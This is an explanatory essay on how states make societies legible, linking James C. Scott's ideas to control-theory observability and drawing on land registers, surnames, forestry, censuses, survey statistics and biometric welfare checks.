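# Legibility and state simplification: how rulers observe the societies they try to steer

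## What it means to make a society readable

In the study of government, legibility is the degree to which a distant administrator can identify, count and compare the people, land and activity of a society. The word also covers the work of making a society legible. James C. Scott (1936–2024), a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale University, gave it this meaning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about large government schemes that failed. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to keep machines and processes on course, has a related idea called observability. A system is observable if an observer can work out its internal condition from the outputs they receive.

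Scott's historical work on power and the mathematics of control theory both start from the premise that anyone who tries to steer a system can respond only to differences they can detect. If a starving district and a prosperous one send in identical figures, the government will treat them identically, whatever the minister intends.

### A tax collector among strangers

Suppose a king's collector has to tax two villages of the same size. The hill village reports a harvest of 400 bushels and the valley village 300, so he takes more from the hill village. But the valley bushel is 50% larger, so the valley's harvest equals 450 hill bushels, and the collector has taxed the poorer village more heavily. He also wants to know who owns each field. In one field, a family ploughs a certain strip, the whole village grazes its animals there after the harvest, and somebody else owns the walnut trees along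 the edge. Every villager knows who may do what, but under local custom the field has no single owner.

The villages are invented, but Scott described the same difficulty in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a short restatement of his argument. In pre-modern states, measures of volume and length varied from place to place, and even with who was dealing with whom. Officials had no overall count of people or wealth, so they either demanded too much and set off flight or revolt, or failed to raise what was available. Local elites deliberately caused some of this ignorance by keeping their communities opaque to hold off the crown. An outsider needed what Scott called a "local tracker" to get by, and a tracker could mislead the person who depended on him.

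The collector solves this problem by replacing the local descriptions with a standard one. He measures every field in the same unit and records one owner and one taxable value for each. The result is a state simplification, which is a standard description, such as a surname, a land parcel or an occupation code, that keeps what an administration needs and drops the rest. The register has no column for grazing rights or walnuts. This omission makes it useful, because a clerk who has never visited the village can now add its fields to those of a thousand other villages. Land maps, permanent surnames and the metre all came from this kind of work.

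The register omits, among other things, knowledge that is hard to write down. Scott borrowed the Greek word *metis* for this local practical knowledge, which people learn through practice in one place, such as which corner floods or how late one can safely sow. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes Scott's definition of metis as knowledge "acquired only by long practice at similar but rarely identical tasks" in *High Modernism made our world*, a Programmable Mutter essay written just after Scott's death in 2024.

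Local descriptions can be precise. Scott's Cato Unbound essay describes a road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so each name tells residents where the road goes, which is what they most want to know. But four other towns nearby also have a Durham Road, and an injured driver who gives that name to an ambulance dispatcher may bleed to death while the dispatcher asks which one. On state maps the road is Route 77. Both kinds of name make the road readable, but to different people. The driver needs the number at least as badly as any official does, which is a reason not to treat legibility as simply something that rulers impose on people.

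### When outputs reveal a hidden condition

Engineers call the internal condition of a system its "state", which here does not mean a government. They ask whether someone who receives only certain measurements can work out the rest of that condition. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call a system unobservable if some state other than zero produces exactly the same outputs as the zero state. For the linear systems they treat, this means that a system is observable exactly when any two different states eventually produce different outputs, since otherwise an observer could not tell them apart.

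Take a district that holds two kinds of wealth, *a* and *b*, say herds and buildings. Officials at the centre receive one figure a year, the total. The first total is 100. If neither kind of wealth grows, the next total is 100 as well, and so is every total after it, and the split could be 60 and 40 or 10 and 90 for ever. Now let *a* grow by 10% a year while *b* stays as it is, and let the officials know this. Totals of 100 and then 106 give them two equations:

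*a* + *b* = 100

1.1*a* + *b* = 106

Subtracting the upper equation from the lower gives 0.1*a* = 6, so *a* = 60 and *b* = 40. The officials have found the size of the herds without counting any animals, because herds and buildings affect the total differently.

Growth alone would not have been enough to reveal the split, because if herds and buildings had both grown by 10%, the next total would have been 110 whatever the mix. Engineers test for this by writing the coefficients of each equation as a row of a matrix and counting the independent rows, which gives the matrix's rank. Two unknowns need two independent rows. The rows (1, 1) and (1.1, 1) are independent, but (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1) are not, because one is a multiple of the other. Dahleh and colleagues also give a theorem that in a linear system with fixed rules and *n* unknowns, anything that cannot be determined from *n* successive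 observations cannot be determined from further ones either. So if two totals are not enough to work out the split between herds and buildings, collecting more totals will not help.

The timing of observations also matters. In one example, a particle swings back and forth while an observer records its position at regular intervals. If the interval is a whole multiple of half the time a full swing takes, the observer can never work out the particle's speed from the records. An official who counts a village's animals on the same day every year has similar trouble tracking herds that leave for the hills and come back.

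All this assumes exact figures. If the later total is wrong by 1, an error of about 1%, and reads 107 instead of 106, then 0.1*a* = 7 and the estimate of the herds rises from 60 to 70. If the growth rates differed by one percentage point instead of ten, the same error would move the estimate by 100, the district's entire wealth. Waiting makes the estimate less sensitive to such errors. After ten years the herds have multiplied by about 2.6, so an error of 1 in that year's total shifts the estimate of the original herds by only about 0.6. But the officials then learn how the district stood a decade ago, and only if the growth rate held all that time. They also need the correct rate, because totals of 100 and 106 fit herds of 30 growing at 20% as well as herds of 60 growing at 10%.

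Observability is a yes-or-no property in theory but a matter of degree in practice. Kang and Xu (2009), in *Computational Analysis of Control Systems Using Dynamic Optimization*, measured the degree by calculating how wrong an estimate could be and still fit the measurements. They studied chains of variables in which the observer measures only one variable, to within a millionth. Every chain passes the textbook test for observability. With two variables, the worst possible error in the estimate of the starting condition was about five millionths. With eight variables it was 17.5% of the true value, and with nine, still fewer than a society has, it was over 100%.

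It can be easier to learn only how things stand now. In the same example, Kang and Xu found that the system's final condition could be recovered to within a few millionths, even where its starting condition could not. They also showed that background knowledge can take the place of a sensor, using the example of a vehicle that nobody measures, followed by two vehicles whose positions an observer does measure. The leader is unobservable by the standard definition if its steering is entirely unknown, but its position and speed can be recovered with a small error if the observer may assume that it does not zigzag beyond a certain limit. Likewise, an official who knows roughly how farmers behave can learn more from a thin tax return than a newcomer could, and such knowledge is part of what the collector gets from his local tracker.

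Governments seldom need to know everything about a society. In *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022) worked out when an observer can infer one chosen quantity without being able to infer the full state of the system. In one application, they used data from areas with plenty of testing to infer the share of people infected in areas with little. Their method requires, among other things, that the chosen quantity influence something a sensor measures, either directly or through other variables.

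The district where nothing grows is a small example of this, since officials there know the total exactly but not how it is split. A treasury can levy a flat tax on total wealth without knowing the split, but a ministry that wants to help herders through a drought cannot tell how much they had to lose. Whether a state simplification does harm therefore depends a good deal on the decision officials base on it, and registers tend to outlast the decisions they were designed for.

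### Where the comparison breaks

An engineer usually takes the system as given and chooses instruments to suit it. *Sensor Placement on a Cantilever Beam Using Observability Gramians* (2025), for example, uses a numerical measure of observability to decide where to put sensors on a beam fixed at one end. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, describes the same practice in power systems and battery management. In the district, the equivalent of adding a sensor is sending somebody to count the herds.

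Rulers can also forbid herding, or make everybody hold their wealth in registered buildings. The old total is then enough, because there is no longer any split to find. In a letter to Cato Unbound (2010), the political theorist Jacob T. Levy wrote that Scott's planners respond to their ignorance by reshaping society, and sometimes breaking it, to make it more knowable. He added that they often succeed to a considerable extent, learning much of what they need for administrative purposes. Governments have many times done the equivalent of bending a beam to suit a badly placed sensor, and the mathematics of observability has no term for what the people concerned lose.

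People react to being measured. When France taxed houses by their doors and windows, peasants built houses with fewer of them, so the tax office's count became a worse guide to a house's size.

Observing a society does not give officials the power to change it. Control theory treats that power as a separate property called controllability, which a system has if the available inputs can move it into the desired condition. Officials who have worked out that a district holds 60 in herds and 40 in buildings cannot shift the balance between them if they can levy only a uniform tax on both. The economist Brad DeLong gave a historical case in Cato Unbound (2010). The emperor Justinian knew that landlords were turning his soldiers into private strongmen, and this worried him gravely. He could not stop it because Flavius Apion, whose strongmen beat tenants who displeased him, also headed the imperial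 bureaucracy. DeLong meant the story partly as a caution to admirers of illegibility, since the countryside's illegibility to the emperor's officials did not protect tenants from a landlord who could read it very well.

### Surveillance, transparency and interpretability

Legibility differs from surveillance, which is the close watching of particular people. A land register makes fields legible without watching anyone, and an informer in a tavern needs no standard categories. The two often occur together, since a file on a person must be kept under a fixed name. Transparency moves information in the opposite direction, with officials disclosing their own conduct so that outsiders can examine it. A government may keep complete registers of its citizens while publishing nothing about itself.

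Having a lot of data about people does not make them legible. In *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, Will Rinehart (2024) applied Scott's idea to online platforms and cited a 2019 Pew Research Center survey about the categories Facebook sorts its users into for advertisers. In the survey, 13% of users thought their categories described them very accurately and 46% somewhat accurately, while 27% felt misdescribed and 11% had no categories. Rinehart concludes that over a third of users are in effect illegible to the company. That goes a little far, because the survey measured what people thought of the labels, and a model that predicts what somebody will click on may use patterns that don't correspond to any label.

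Interpretability researchers study such patterns to make the AI model itself readable, explaining how it arrives at its outputs in terms people can follow. A model might sort households into finer groups than any census does, while the officials who use it don't know what distinguishes the groups. Farrell's Programmable Mutter essay places large language models, the systems behind chatbots, outside both of Scott's kinds of knowledge, as neither written rules nor *metis*. He called them "powerful but incomprehensible" and left open whether they would ease or worsen the problems Scott described.

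A tax collector could return to a field and measure it again, and a villager who disputed the entry in his register could go with him and argue. Neither could go back to the field to check a distinction that exists only inside a model. For any means of reading a society, from the bushel to the satellite image, it is therefore worth asking who can distinguish which conditions of society and who can check those distinctions.

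## Land maps, surnames and standard measures

A cadastre is an official register of land parcels, usually with a map, that records boundaries, owners and taxable value. Rulers who lacked one could not tell who farmed what, so they mostly taxed whole communities, left the villagers or their lord to divide the bill, and collected the tax poorly. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott cites the historian James Collins's finding that no community in seventeenth-century France paid more than a third of its assessment for the main land tax. The crown made up the shortfall with forced loans and the sale of offices, or quartered soldiers on towns, often ruining the towns.

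### From shared rights to numbered parcels

Scott put together an imaginary village from customs he had read about or met in South-East Asia to show what a surveyor has to deal with. Each family has the use of certain plots in the main growing season. Every seven years the village shares the plots out again, based on each family's size and how many of its adults can work. After the harvest any family may graze its animals on all of the land. A tree belongs to the family that planted it, whoever now uses the plot, but fallen fruit belongs to whoever picks it up. If a storm brings the tree down, the family keeps the trunk, the neighbours take the branches and a poor villager may carry off the twigs. Some customs are harsh. In a severe famine the village stops feeding wives who have not yet had children and expects them to go back where they came from.

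In *The Limits of Informational Capacity*, Degrave (2024) describes how French officials turned arrangements like these into a register, in the national survey that Napoleon began in 1807. In the first year, surveyors mapped the boundary of the commune, the smallest unit of local government. Over the next year or more, they measured and drew each property. Experts then valued every property, and officials used the values to assess the land tax. In any cadastre of this kind, a register links each lot on the map to the person who owes the tax on it.

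Suppose such surveyors reach Scott's village in the fourth year of its cycle. They map each plot and record the family now farming it as the owner. That family had the right to use the plot for only three more years, but now owns it permanently, while a young couple who expected a share at the next division get nothing. The survey also leaves out the rights to grazing and trees, as the tax collector's register did.

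The map deliberately shows only the shape and position of each parcel, so surveyors can follow the same procedure everywhere. Assessors then add a soil class, a usual crop and an average yield. They record a field as wheat and ignore the bedding straw, rabbits, frogs and mushrooms that people also get from it. An average yield hides the bad years, and Scott traces many of Europe's rural tax revolts to fixed demands on farmers whose harvests varied widely. The map starts to go out of date as soon as the surveyors leave, because people keep inheriting, selling and dividing land.

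Surveyors could not map some forms of land tenure, and governments have generally changed the tenure to suit the map. On the large Norwegian farm, or *gard*, each household held a share of the farm's value but owned no particular piece of ground. An administration could in principle record such customs instead. In Napoleon's time, a French deputy called Lalouette proposed that officials collect and classify all local practices and give them the force of law. But practice varied even from farm to farm, so choosing which version to record meant choosing who lost out, and the centralisers wanted a single national law of property.

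Formalising land ownership shifted power as well as land. Under the Permanent Settlement in British India, the people who paid the land tax became full owners, while millions of cultivators and labourers lost their customary access. In the Mekong Delta, some Vietnamese clerks who understood French title deeds became landlords of whole villages, whose inhabitants had thought they were opening up free common land.

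Taxation without a cadastre was also unfair. A French progress report of 1817, which Degrave cites, put the average land-tax rate at 16.6% in the department of Cantal and 10% in neighbouring Haute-Loire. Within a department, some people paid 2.4% and others 50%. Napoleon's officials insisted that they wanted the cadastre to make taxation fairer, not to raise more revenue.

### Names and measures

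A list of owners is of little use if too many of them share a name. Scott asks the reader to imagine a medieval English tax collector dealing with a male population in which 90% had one of six Christian names. Clerks added a second name based on a trade, a place or the father's name, and invented one if the man offered none. Many of these second names existed only on paper until inheritance rules gave eldest sons a reason to keep their father's. When Florence tried to register its subjects in 1427, the share of households declaring a second name fell with distance from the tax office, from a third in the city to a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside.

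Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, imposed surnames by decree in 1849. Towns received pages from an alphabetical catalogue of surnames, so in some places everyone's surname began with the same letter. The planners forecast that a full list of taxpayers might cost 20,000 pesos and bring in at least 100,000 a year. But local officials rarely recorded people's previous names, so they had great difficulty tracing property or taxes from before the change.

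Units of measurement varied as much as names. In eighteenth-century France a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. Local units often measured what farmers most wanted to know. An Irish "farm of one cow" could feed one cow, whatever its acreage. Local units also let powerful people cheat. A lord who did not dare raise the number of bushels due as rent could demand heaped bushels instead of level ones and collect 25% more. The historian Witold Kula, Scott's source here, estimated that the bushel used for the main feudal rent grew by a third between 1674 and 1716.

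On the eve of the French Revolution, commoners' petitions consistently asked for equal measures, while those of the clergy and nobility did not mention them. The metric system therefore met a popular demand as well as suiting tax officials. People were still slow to adopt it. Many marked the old units on their metre sticks, and as late as 1828 the metre was used more in official business than in daily life.

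### A forest planted to match the table

Scott's best-known case of simplification concerns trees. Between about 1765 and 1800, foresters in Prussia and Saxony, worried about a shortage of wood, developed ways to predict a forest's yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They tagged every tree with the matching nail, and he counted the leftover nails to get an inventory of the plot. Mathematicians calculated the timber in a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size and checked the figures against real trees. A forester could use the resulting tables to estimate the stock and growth of a whole forest.

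Up to this point the foresters had only described the forest. Their successors cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and replanted the forest with trees of the same age in straight rows. Real trees now differed less from the standard tree, so the same tables fitted them better.

The first crop, largely Norway spruce, grew extremely well and reversed the decline in the wood supply. A crop might take eighty years to mature, so a forester could spend an entire career under the new method and see only success. Peasants, however, lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old forest had provided. Foresters ran into trouble with the second crop. Scott quotes a forestry expert who put the loss of production at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. According to Scott, the first crop had lived off soil built up by the mixed forest, and clearing dead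 wood and undergrowth had removed what would have renewed that soil. German foresters later put up nesting boxes for the missing owls and woodpeckers, and schoolchildren tended ant colonies, but the forests still had only one species of tree.

The forest is good evidence that people can destroy something they depend on because their records leave it out. It is a poorer guide to how societies behave. Scott himself points out that taxpayers, unlike trees, are political actors who can run away, cheat and revolt.

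### Scott's argument, premise by premise

Rulers have often governed from a distance through local lords, without needing standard descriptions of the society. The starting premise of Scott's general argument, that nobody can control a society from a distance without such descriptions, is therefore too strong as it stands, though it holds for direct rule. *Fiscal legibility and state development*, a 2024 article on colonial Mexico, explains that rulers who govern through a local elite give up revenue and control to it. Better information about the local economy lets rulers check on their intermediaries, so replacing them with direct agents becomes more attractive.

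Scott argues that standard descriptions leave out local practical knowledge. He gives the example of the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt production by doing exactly what the rulebook requires. How much harm it does to leave out this knowledge depends on what officials have to decide. Pooling standard reports can also reveal facts that no local person knows. Scott cites the American Centers for Disease Control, which used a network of sample hospitals to identify Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS.

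Officials who act on a simplified description of society change society to resemble it. Many examples support this, including the forest and the French peasants who built houses with fewer windows. Degrave found suggestive evidence that communes privatised more of their common land once surveyors had mapped it. But people can also comply with a reform only on paper. Before the First World War, the Russian government tried to replace peasants' scattered strips, of which one household might have ten or fifteen, with consolidated farms. Some peasants registered a consolidation but kept ploughing their strips. During the war, officials still had no idea how much grain or how many draught animals they could reasonably demand, so they ruined some farmers while others hoarded.

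Scott holds that a full-scale disaster requires four things together: simplifications like these, a high-modernist ideology (an uncritical confidence that planners can redesign society on scientific lines), an authoritarian government prepared to force the design through, and a civil society too weak to resist.

Soviet collectivization matches this closely. From 1929 Stalin's government forced peasants into large collective farms, which planners expected to work like mechanised factories, and deported or killed many who resisted. More than five million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Scott judges the collective farms a failure at growing food but a success at letting officials find and take it, since one farm with a delivery quota was much easier to monitor than hundreds of households. That success is evidence against blaming the disaster on missing knowledge, because people starved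 in large part when officials took grain that the new farms had made easier to find. The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that collectivization failed because of bad incentives, not neglect of local knowledge.

Tanzania offers a rough comparison with the Soviet Union. Between 1973 and 1976 Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million people, often by force, into planned villages meant to modernise farming. Food production fell, partly because of drought, but the death toll was nothing like the Soviet one. Nyerere's state was weaker and less ruthless than Stalin's, and many peasants left the new villages. The milder outcome fits Scott's conditions, but the two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

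Legibility can also lead to deaths even when no plan fails. In May 1941, under German occupation, the Amsterdam statistics office mapped the city's Jews, with one dot for every ten people, using a compulsory registration and the unusually complete Dutch population register. The occupiers eventually deported 65,000 of them. The map was dangerous because it was accurate, so the harm did not come from a lack of local practical knowledge. Scott uses the case to show how legibility increases a government's power, whatever its purpose.

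### Objections to the argument

In a 1999 review, the political scientist David Laitin complained that Scott's evidence was selective, since an author who can choose from all of history will always find cases that fit. Scott can partly answer this, because he never said that simplification usually fails, and he calls it an unremarkable tool of modern government. But he did say that disaster needs all four conditions, and nobody can establish that by studying only disasters. He had drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American regional development scheme of the 1930s, which would have shown high-modernist planning in a democracy, but he cut it for length.

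The charge that Scott ignored markets is less fair. In his introduction he calls large-scale capitalism "just as much an agency of homogenization" as the state, except that for capitalists simplification has to pay. His cases support this. Dutch speculators who invested in draining land, for example, wanted maps so they would know which plot they would get. The need to make a profit limits simplification somewhat, but slowly, since spruce was profitable for eighty years. Farrell argues instead, in his Programmable Mutter essay, that modern standards of living depend on the abstractions that states and markets use, that almost nobody wants to go back, and that Scott never offered an alternative as compelling as his criticism.

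Registration also benefits the people in the register. A medieval taxpayer with a fixed name could avoid paying the same tax twice, and his son could use the name to claim his land. *Going the Last Mile* (2025), an article on social welfare and pensions in Latin America, uses later work by Scott and his colleagues to make the point that a state must be able to locate each citizen unambiguously if it wants to improve people's lives. Scott accepts these benefits and asks readers to weigh them against the harms case by case. Much depends on whose name is recorded. A recorded title can protect a widow from a grasping neighbour, but Scott's imaginary village already set land aside for widows with children, and a surveyor who listed only the current farmer would have ended that practice.

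### Do registers make states stronger?

Political scientists have tried to test Scott's ideas on many countries at once, which avoids the problem of hand-picked cases. Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, recorded whether the governments of 85 states, from 1789 onwards, had institutions such as a regular census, statistical yearbooks and population registers. A government can have all of these and still collect poor information, so Lee and Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, looked at whether people knew their own age.

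People can usually give their exact age if they need it to vote, enrol a child in school or draw a pension, and if they keep dated papers at home. Others round to a number like 30 or 35. Demographers call the resulting excess of round numbers age heaping. Because true ages are spread fairly smoothly across a population, they can use this excess to estimate how many people are guessing. If everybody answered correctly, about 10% of ages would end in each digit. Suppose that 28% end in 0, 20% in 5 and 6.5% in each of the other eight digits. The excess is 18 points at 0 and 10 at 5, so at least 28% of people gave a wrong last digit. The Myers index, a standard measure of heaping, works this way but corrects for the fact that a population normally has more people aged 30 than 39.

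Lee and Zhang assembled data on how accurately people reported their ages in more than 75 countries between 1950 and 2012. Where reporting was more accurate, civil war was less likely to break out, even after allowing for economic conditions. They call what they measured state presence, the extent to which people have to take the state into account in daily life. State presence differs from competence, since Italians who bribe an inspector are also taking the state into account.

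Age heaping may also reflect how well people handle numbers. A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari examined this in *Cognition, Culture, and State Capacity*, using nineteenth-century Italian census data broken down by province, education, sex and marital status. They concluded that heaping does track individual skill, but that culture and state capacity also affect it. A high heaping score could therefore mean a thinly administered country or a poorly schooled one.

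*No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) uses statistics from many countries and the histories of Argentina and Chile to suggest that better information helps governments build the capacity to tax. Degrave notes that in both countries the cadastre depended heavily on the elite's cooperation.

Her own study tests the link in France, where a strong central government should have made it easy to find. She dated the survey's arrival in 2,697 cantons, the districts above the commune, and compared departments where it advanced quickly with those where it advanced slowly. Land-tax revenue did not rise as the survey progressed, and if anything fell. Officials billeted soldiers on late payers just as often.

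Politics explains much of this. In 1821 a new law made the survey optional, left the valuation to local landowners and abandoned the aim of evening out the tax between communes. Governments also came to rely more on indirect taxes, which rose from about 20% of ordinary revenue to around 60%. Officials largely stopped using the information they had. Degrave compared neighbouring cantons on either side of the 1821 change and found that by 1881, places with the earlier, centrally run survey were paying more direct tax per head. This comparison is less reliable, because those places also tended to be nearer administrative capitals and have less forest, and she could adjust only for the differences she had measured. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), the journal version of her study, suggests that the effects of legibility may remain local in unstable political conditions.

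In the late 2000s the Italian land agency laid aerial photographs over its digital land map, identified more than two million parcels with buildings missing from the register, and acted on what it found. In *Ghost-House Busters* (2016), Lorenzo Casaburi and Ugo Troiano studied how voters reacted by comparing towns with more and fewer of these parcels. A one-standard-deviation increase in the programme's intensity raised the re-election rate of local incumbents by 4.8%. The effect was larger where people were less tolerant of tax evasion and where public services worked better. French landowners had used their influence to weaken the cadastre, but Italians whose houses were already registered stood to gain from a more complete register.

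### Fingerprints at the ration shop

Governments also need to identify people when they hand out benefits. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, poor households buy subsidised grain from ration shops, but some of the grain the government sends never reaches them. To reduce this leakage, the government began requiring buyers to give a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop checked against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar evaluated the requirement in a randomised experiment covering 15.1 million beneficiaries (*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, 2020).

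The fingerprint check on its own did not reduce leakage. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and entitled people who had not previously registered an identity number received 10% less grain. A fingerprint shows who came to the counter, but it does little to stop a shopkeeper from handing over less than he records. Later the government used the electronic sales records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced its deliveries to match. Leakage then fell sharply, but households also received significantly less. This second reform was not randomly assigned, so the evidence on it is weaker.

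The same researchers had found better results in Andhra Pradesh. *Building State Capacity* (2016) studied the state's introduction of biometric cards for paying pensions and public-works wages, which took place in random order across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people. Wage payments became faster, more predictable and less corrupt, and people did not lose access to the programmes. Officials kept paying people who had no card.

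## The census and official statistics

Unlike the fingerprint reader in a ration shop, which identifies one person at a time, a census produces totals, such as how many people live in each place on a given day and how many of them are children or renters. The agency that runs it has to collect names and addresses to do this, and much of the law on official statistics exists to stop anyone from using those details to find, tax or arrest the people who answered.

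### Counting everyone and estimating who was missed

A census starts with a list of addresses. Each household gets a form or a code for answering online, and census takers visit those that do not reply. If nobody comes to the door, they may ask a neighbour. If that fails too, statisticians impute the household, which means they fill in a likely number of people with likely characteristics, based on similar homes.

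The census can miss people at every stage. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* (2025) lists groups it may miss: people whose homes are not on the address list, people who move often, people who distrust government and people who have trouble reading the form. To estimate how many people the 2020 US census had missed, the Census Bureau ran a post-enumeration survey, in which it interviewed a separate sample of households and matched the people it found to census records.

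Suppose a census correctly records 900 people in a neighbourhood. Interviewers working independently then find 800 people there, and 720 of them match a census record, so the census caught 90% of the people in the survey. If it caught 90% of everyone, the neighbourhood has 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000 residents, and the census missed 100. The general formula is

*N* = *C* × *P* ÷ *M*

where *C* is the number of people correctly counted in the census, *P* the number found by the survey and *M* the number of matches. The method assumes that people who were in the census are no likelier than others to be in the survey. If another 50 residents hide from every official who knocks, they appear on neither list, and the estimate stays at 1,000.

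For the country as a whole, the errors nearly cancelled out. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) put the net undercount at 0.24%, or 782,000 people, too few to distinguish from zero. The same survey estimated 18.8 million omissions, meaning people the census had not correctly counted. About 7 million duplicate or otherwise mistaken records and about 11 million imputed people made up for nearly all of them in the national total. They did not make up for them group by group:

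| Group | Net error in the 2020 census |
|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −5.64% |
| Hispanic people | −4.99% |
| Black people | −3.30% |
| Children under 5 | −2.79% |
| Men aged 18 to 29 | −2.25% |
| Renters | −1.48% |
| Homeowners | +0.43% |
| Non-Hispanic white people | +1.64% |
| Asian people | +2.62% |
| Women aged 50 and over | +2.63% |

The Hispanic undercount was more than three times the 1.54% estimated for 2010. For small children, demographic analysis gave an even larger shortfall of 5.4%. This method estimates the population from births, deaths, migration and Medicare enrolment, without using the census. By this method, the national undercount fell from 5.2% in 1940 to 0.35% in 2020, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality's *Census Accuracy* (2024). But migration is hard to measure, and the National Academies judged the resulting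 range of estimates for young Hispanic people too wide to be useful in *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023). Demographic analysis also found an excess of round ages, probably in part because neighbours were guessing. Lee and Zhang used such an excess as a sign of weak state presence.

Errors in state counts matter politically because the census determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The Congressional Research Service lists six states with significant undercounts, led by Arkansas at 5.04%, and eight with overcounts, including New York at 3.44%. New York lost a seat after 2020 that it would have kept with 89 more residents counted, even though its count was already over 600,000 too high. The Census Bureau does not use the survey behind these estimates to correct the census, and in 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law forbids using sampling to divide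 House seats among the states.

### What a sample can stand for

Most official statistics come from surveys much smaller than a census. Early in 2026 the UK's Labour Force Survey, the source of the country's unemployment rate, had answers for 68,845 people, or about one resident in a thousand. A sample that small can represent the population if the agency picks people at random. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the standard error of a proportion *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), and about 95% of samples give a figure within two standard errors of the true one. The size of the country hardly affects this error. If 5% of people are unemployed, a sample of 1,000 will usually give a figure between 3.6% and 6.4%, and a sample of 60,000 a figure between 4.8% and 5.2%.

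This reasoning fails when the people who answer differ from those who don't. An agency might invite 1,000 people, of whom 100 are unemployed. If 20 of the unemployed and 243 of the other 900 answer, the survey's estimate of unemployment would be 20 out of 263, or 7.6%, when the true rate is 10%. Inviting 10,000 people would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be 7.6%.

The fewer people answer a survey, the more its estimate rests on assumptions about those who don't. If a quarter of the sample responds and 4% of those are unemployed, the rate for the whole sample could be anything from 1% to 76%. If 98% respond, it must be between 3.9% and 5.9%. Statisticians narrow the range by weighting. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) weights its labour survey by age, sex, location and housing tenure, so that if few young people answer, each one who does counts for more.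 Weighting removes the bias only if the young people who answer resemble those who don't.

The response rate of the UK's labour force survey fell from 47.6% in mid-2013 to 14.6% a decade later, according to Thomas (2026) in *The UK’s flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable*. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended publications based on the survey, and from 2024 its figures lost their status as accredited statistics. By the end of 2025 the number of responses had nearly returned to its pre-pandemic level, partly because the ONS was selecting more households, and the margins of error for the employment rate had also recovered. But the response rate in early 2026 was still only 25.5%, or 29.1% including households whose answers the ONS had imputed, so a risk of bias remains.

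Interviewers return to each household for five successive quarters. People in their sixties made up 15.6% of those who answered the first time but 23.1% of those who answered every time, while the share in their twenties fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. Weighting can correct for age, but unemployed people are also more likely to drop out, and that is harder to correct for because the survey is meant to measure how many people are unemployed. Of the households that don't take part, most refuse outright, and interviewers fail to reach only about 15%. Other countries have similar problems. The Economics Observatory's *Labour market statistics* reports that response to the main US labour survey fell from over 90% in 2010 to below 70%.

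### Agreeing on what counts as the same

Even if everyone responds, somebody has to decide which people to count together. Alain Desrosières, a French official statistician and historian, called such decisions conventions of equivalence in *The Politics of Large Numbers* (1993). To count the unemployed, officials first have to agree that a laid-off welder and a graduate looking for a first job belong in the same category. Under the international standard, anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed, however many hours they wanted. A ten-hour threshold would give a higher unemployment figure from the same interviews.

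Desrosières thought a statistic such as the unemployment figure could be both a product of agreement and a real fact about society. Once governments, unions and newspapers all use the same convention, they can rely on the number and argue from it, and the convention becomes hard to change.

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Making Up People* (1986) and later essays that people, unlike rocks, learn how others have classified them and react. They may adopt the label, organise under it or reject it. The classifiers then have to revise the category because its members have changed. Hacking called this a looping effect.

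We can use the US census category "Hispanic" to test whether Hacking is right. If he is, people should increasingly describe themselves by the label after officials introduce it, and their reactions should lead officials to change it. The Census Bureau first asked a sample of households about Hispanic origin in 1970. Some residents of the central and southern United States mistakenly ticked "Central or South American". The Bureau has asked everybody since 1980.

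The sociologist G. Cristina Mora traced the spread of the label "Hispanic" in *Making Hispanics* (2014). Mexican American, Puerto Rican and Cuban groups had mostly organised separately. National figures for a single Hispanic population helped activists claim public money and helped Spanish-language broadcasters sell advertising, so both promoted the label. This is close to what Hacking described, except that activists had also pressed the Census Bureau for the category, so some of the shared identity came before the official count.

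The evidence on how individuals see themselves is weaker. In a 2011 Pew Research Center survey, after three decades of the census question, 24% of Hispanic adults said they most often called themselves Hispanic or Latino, while 51% used their family's country of origin. In 2020, 42% of Hispanic people gave their race only as "some other race", and in 2024 the government did revise the category, adopting new standards that merge the questions on race and Hispanic origin. Hacking's claim therefore holds up better for organisations and forms than for how people describe themselves. Nobody can say how much of a common identity would have grown out of language and migration without any census question.

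### How census tables helped to intern Japanese Americans

Officials use an administrative register, a file on identified people or properties, to decide individual cases, whereas a statistic describes a group. The occupiers of Amsterdam worked from a register, while the US Army got much of what it needed from statistics.

Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau produced tables from the 1940 census showing where people of Japanese ancestry lived. The army used such tables, some broken down by city block, to plan the removal of about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast to camps. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson documented this in 2000. The tables contained no names, so the Bureau could maintain that it had kept every answer confidential.

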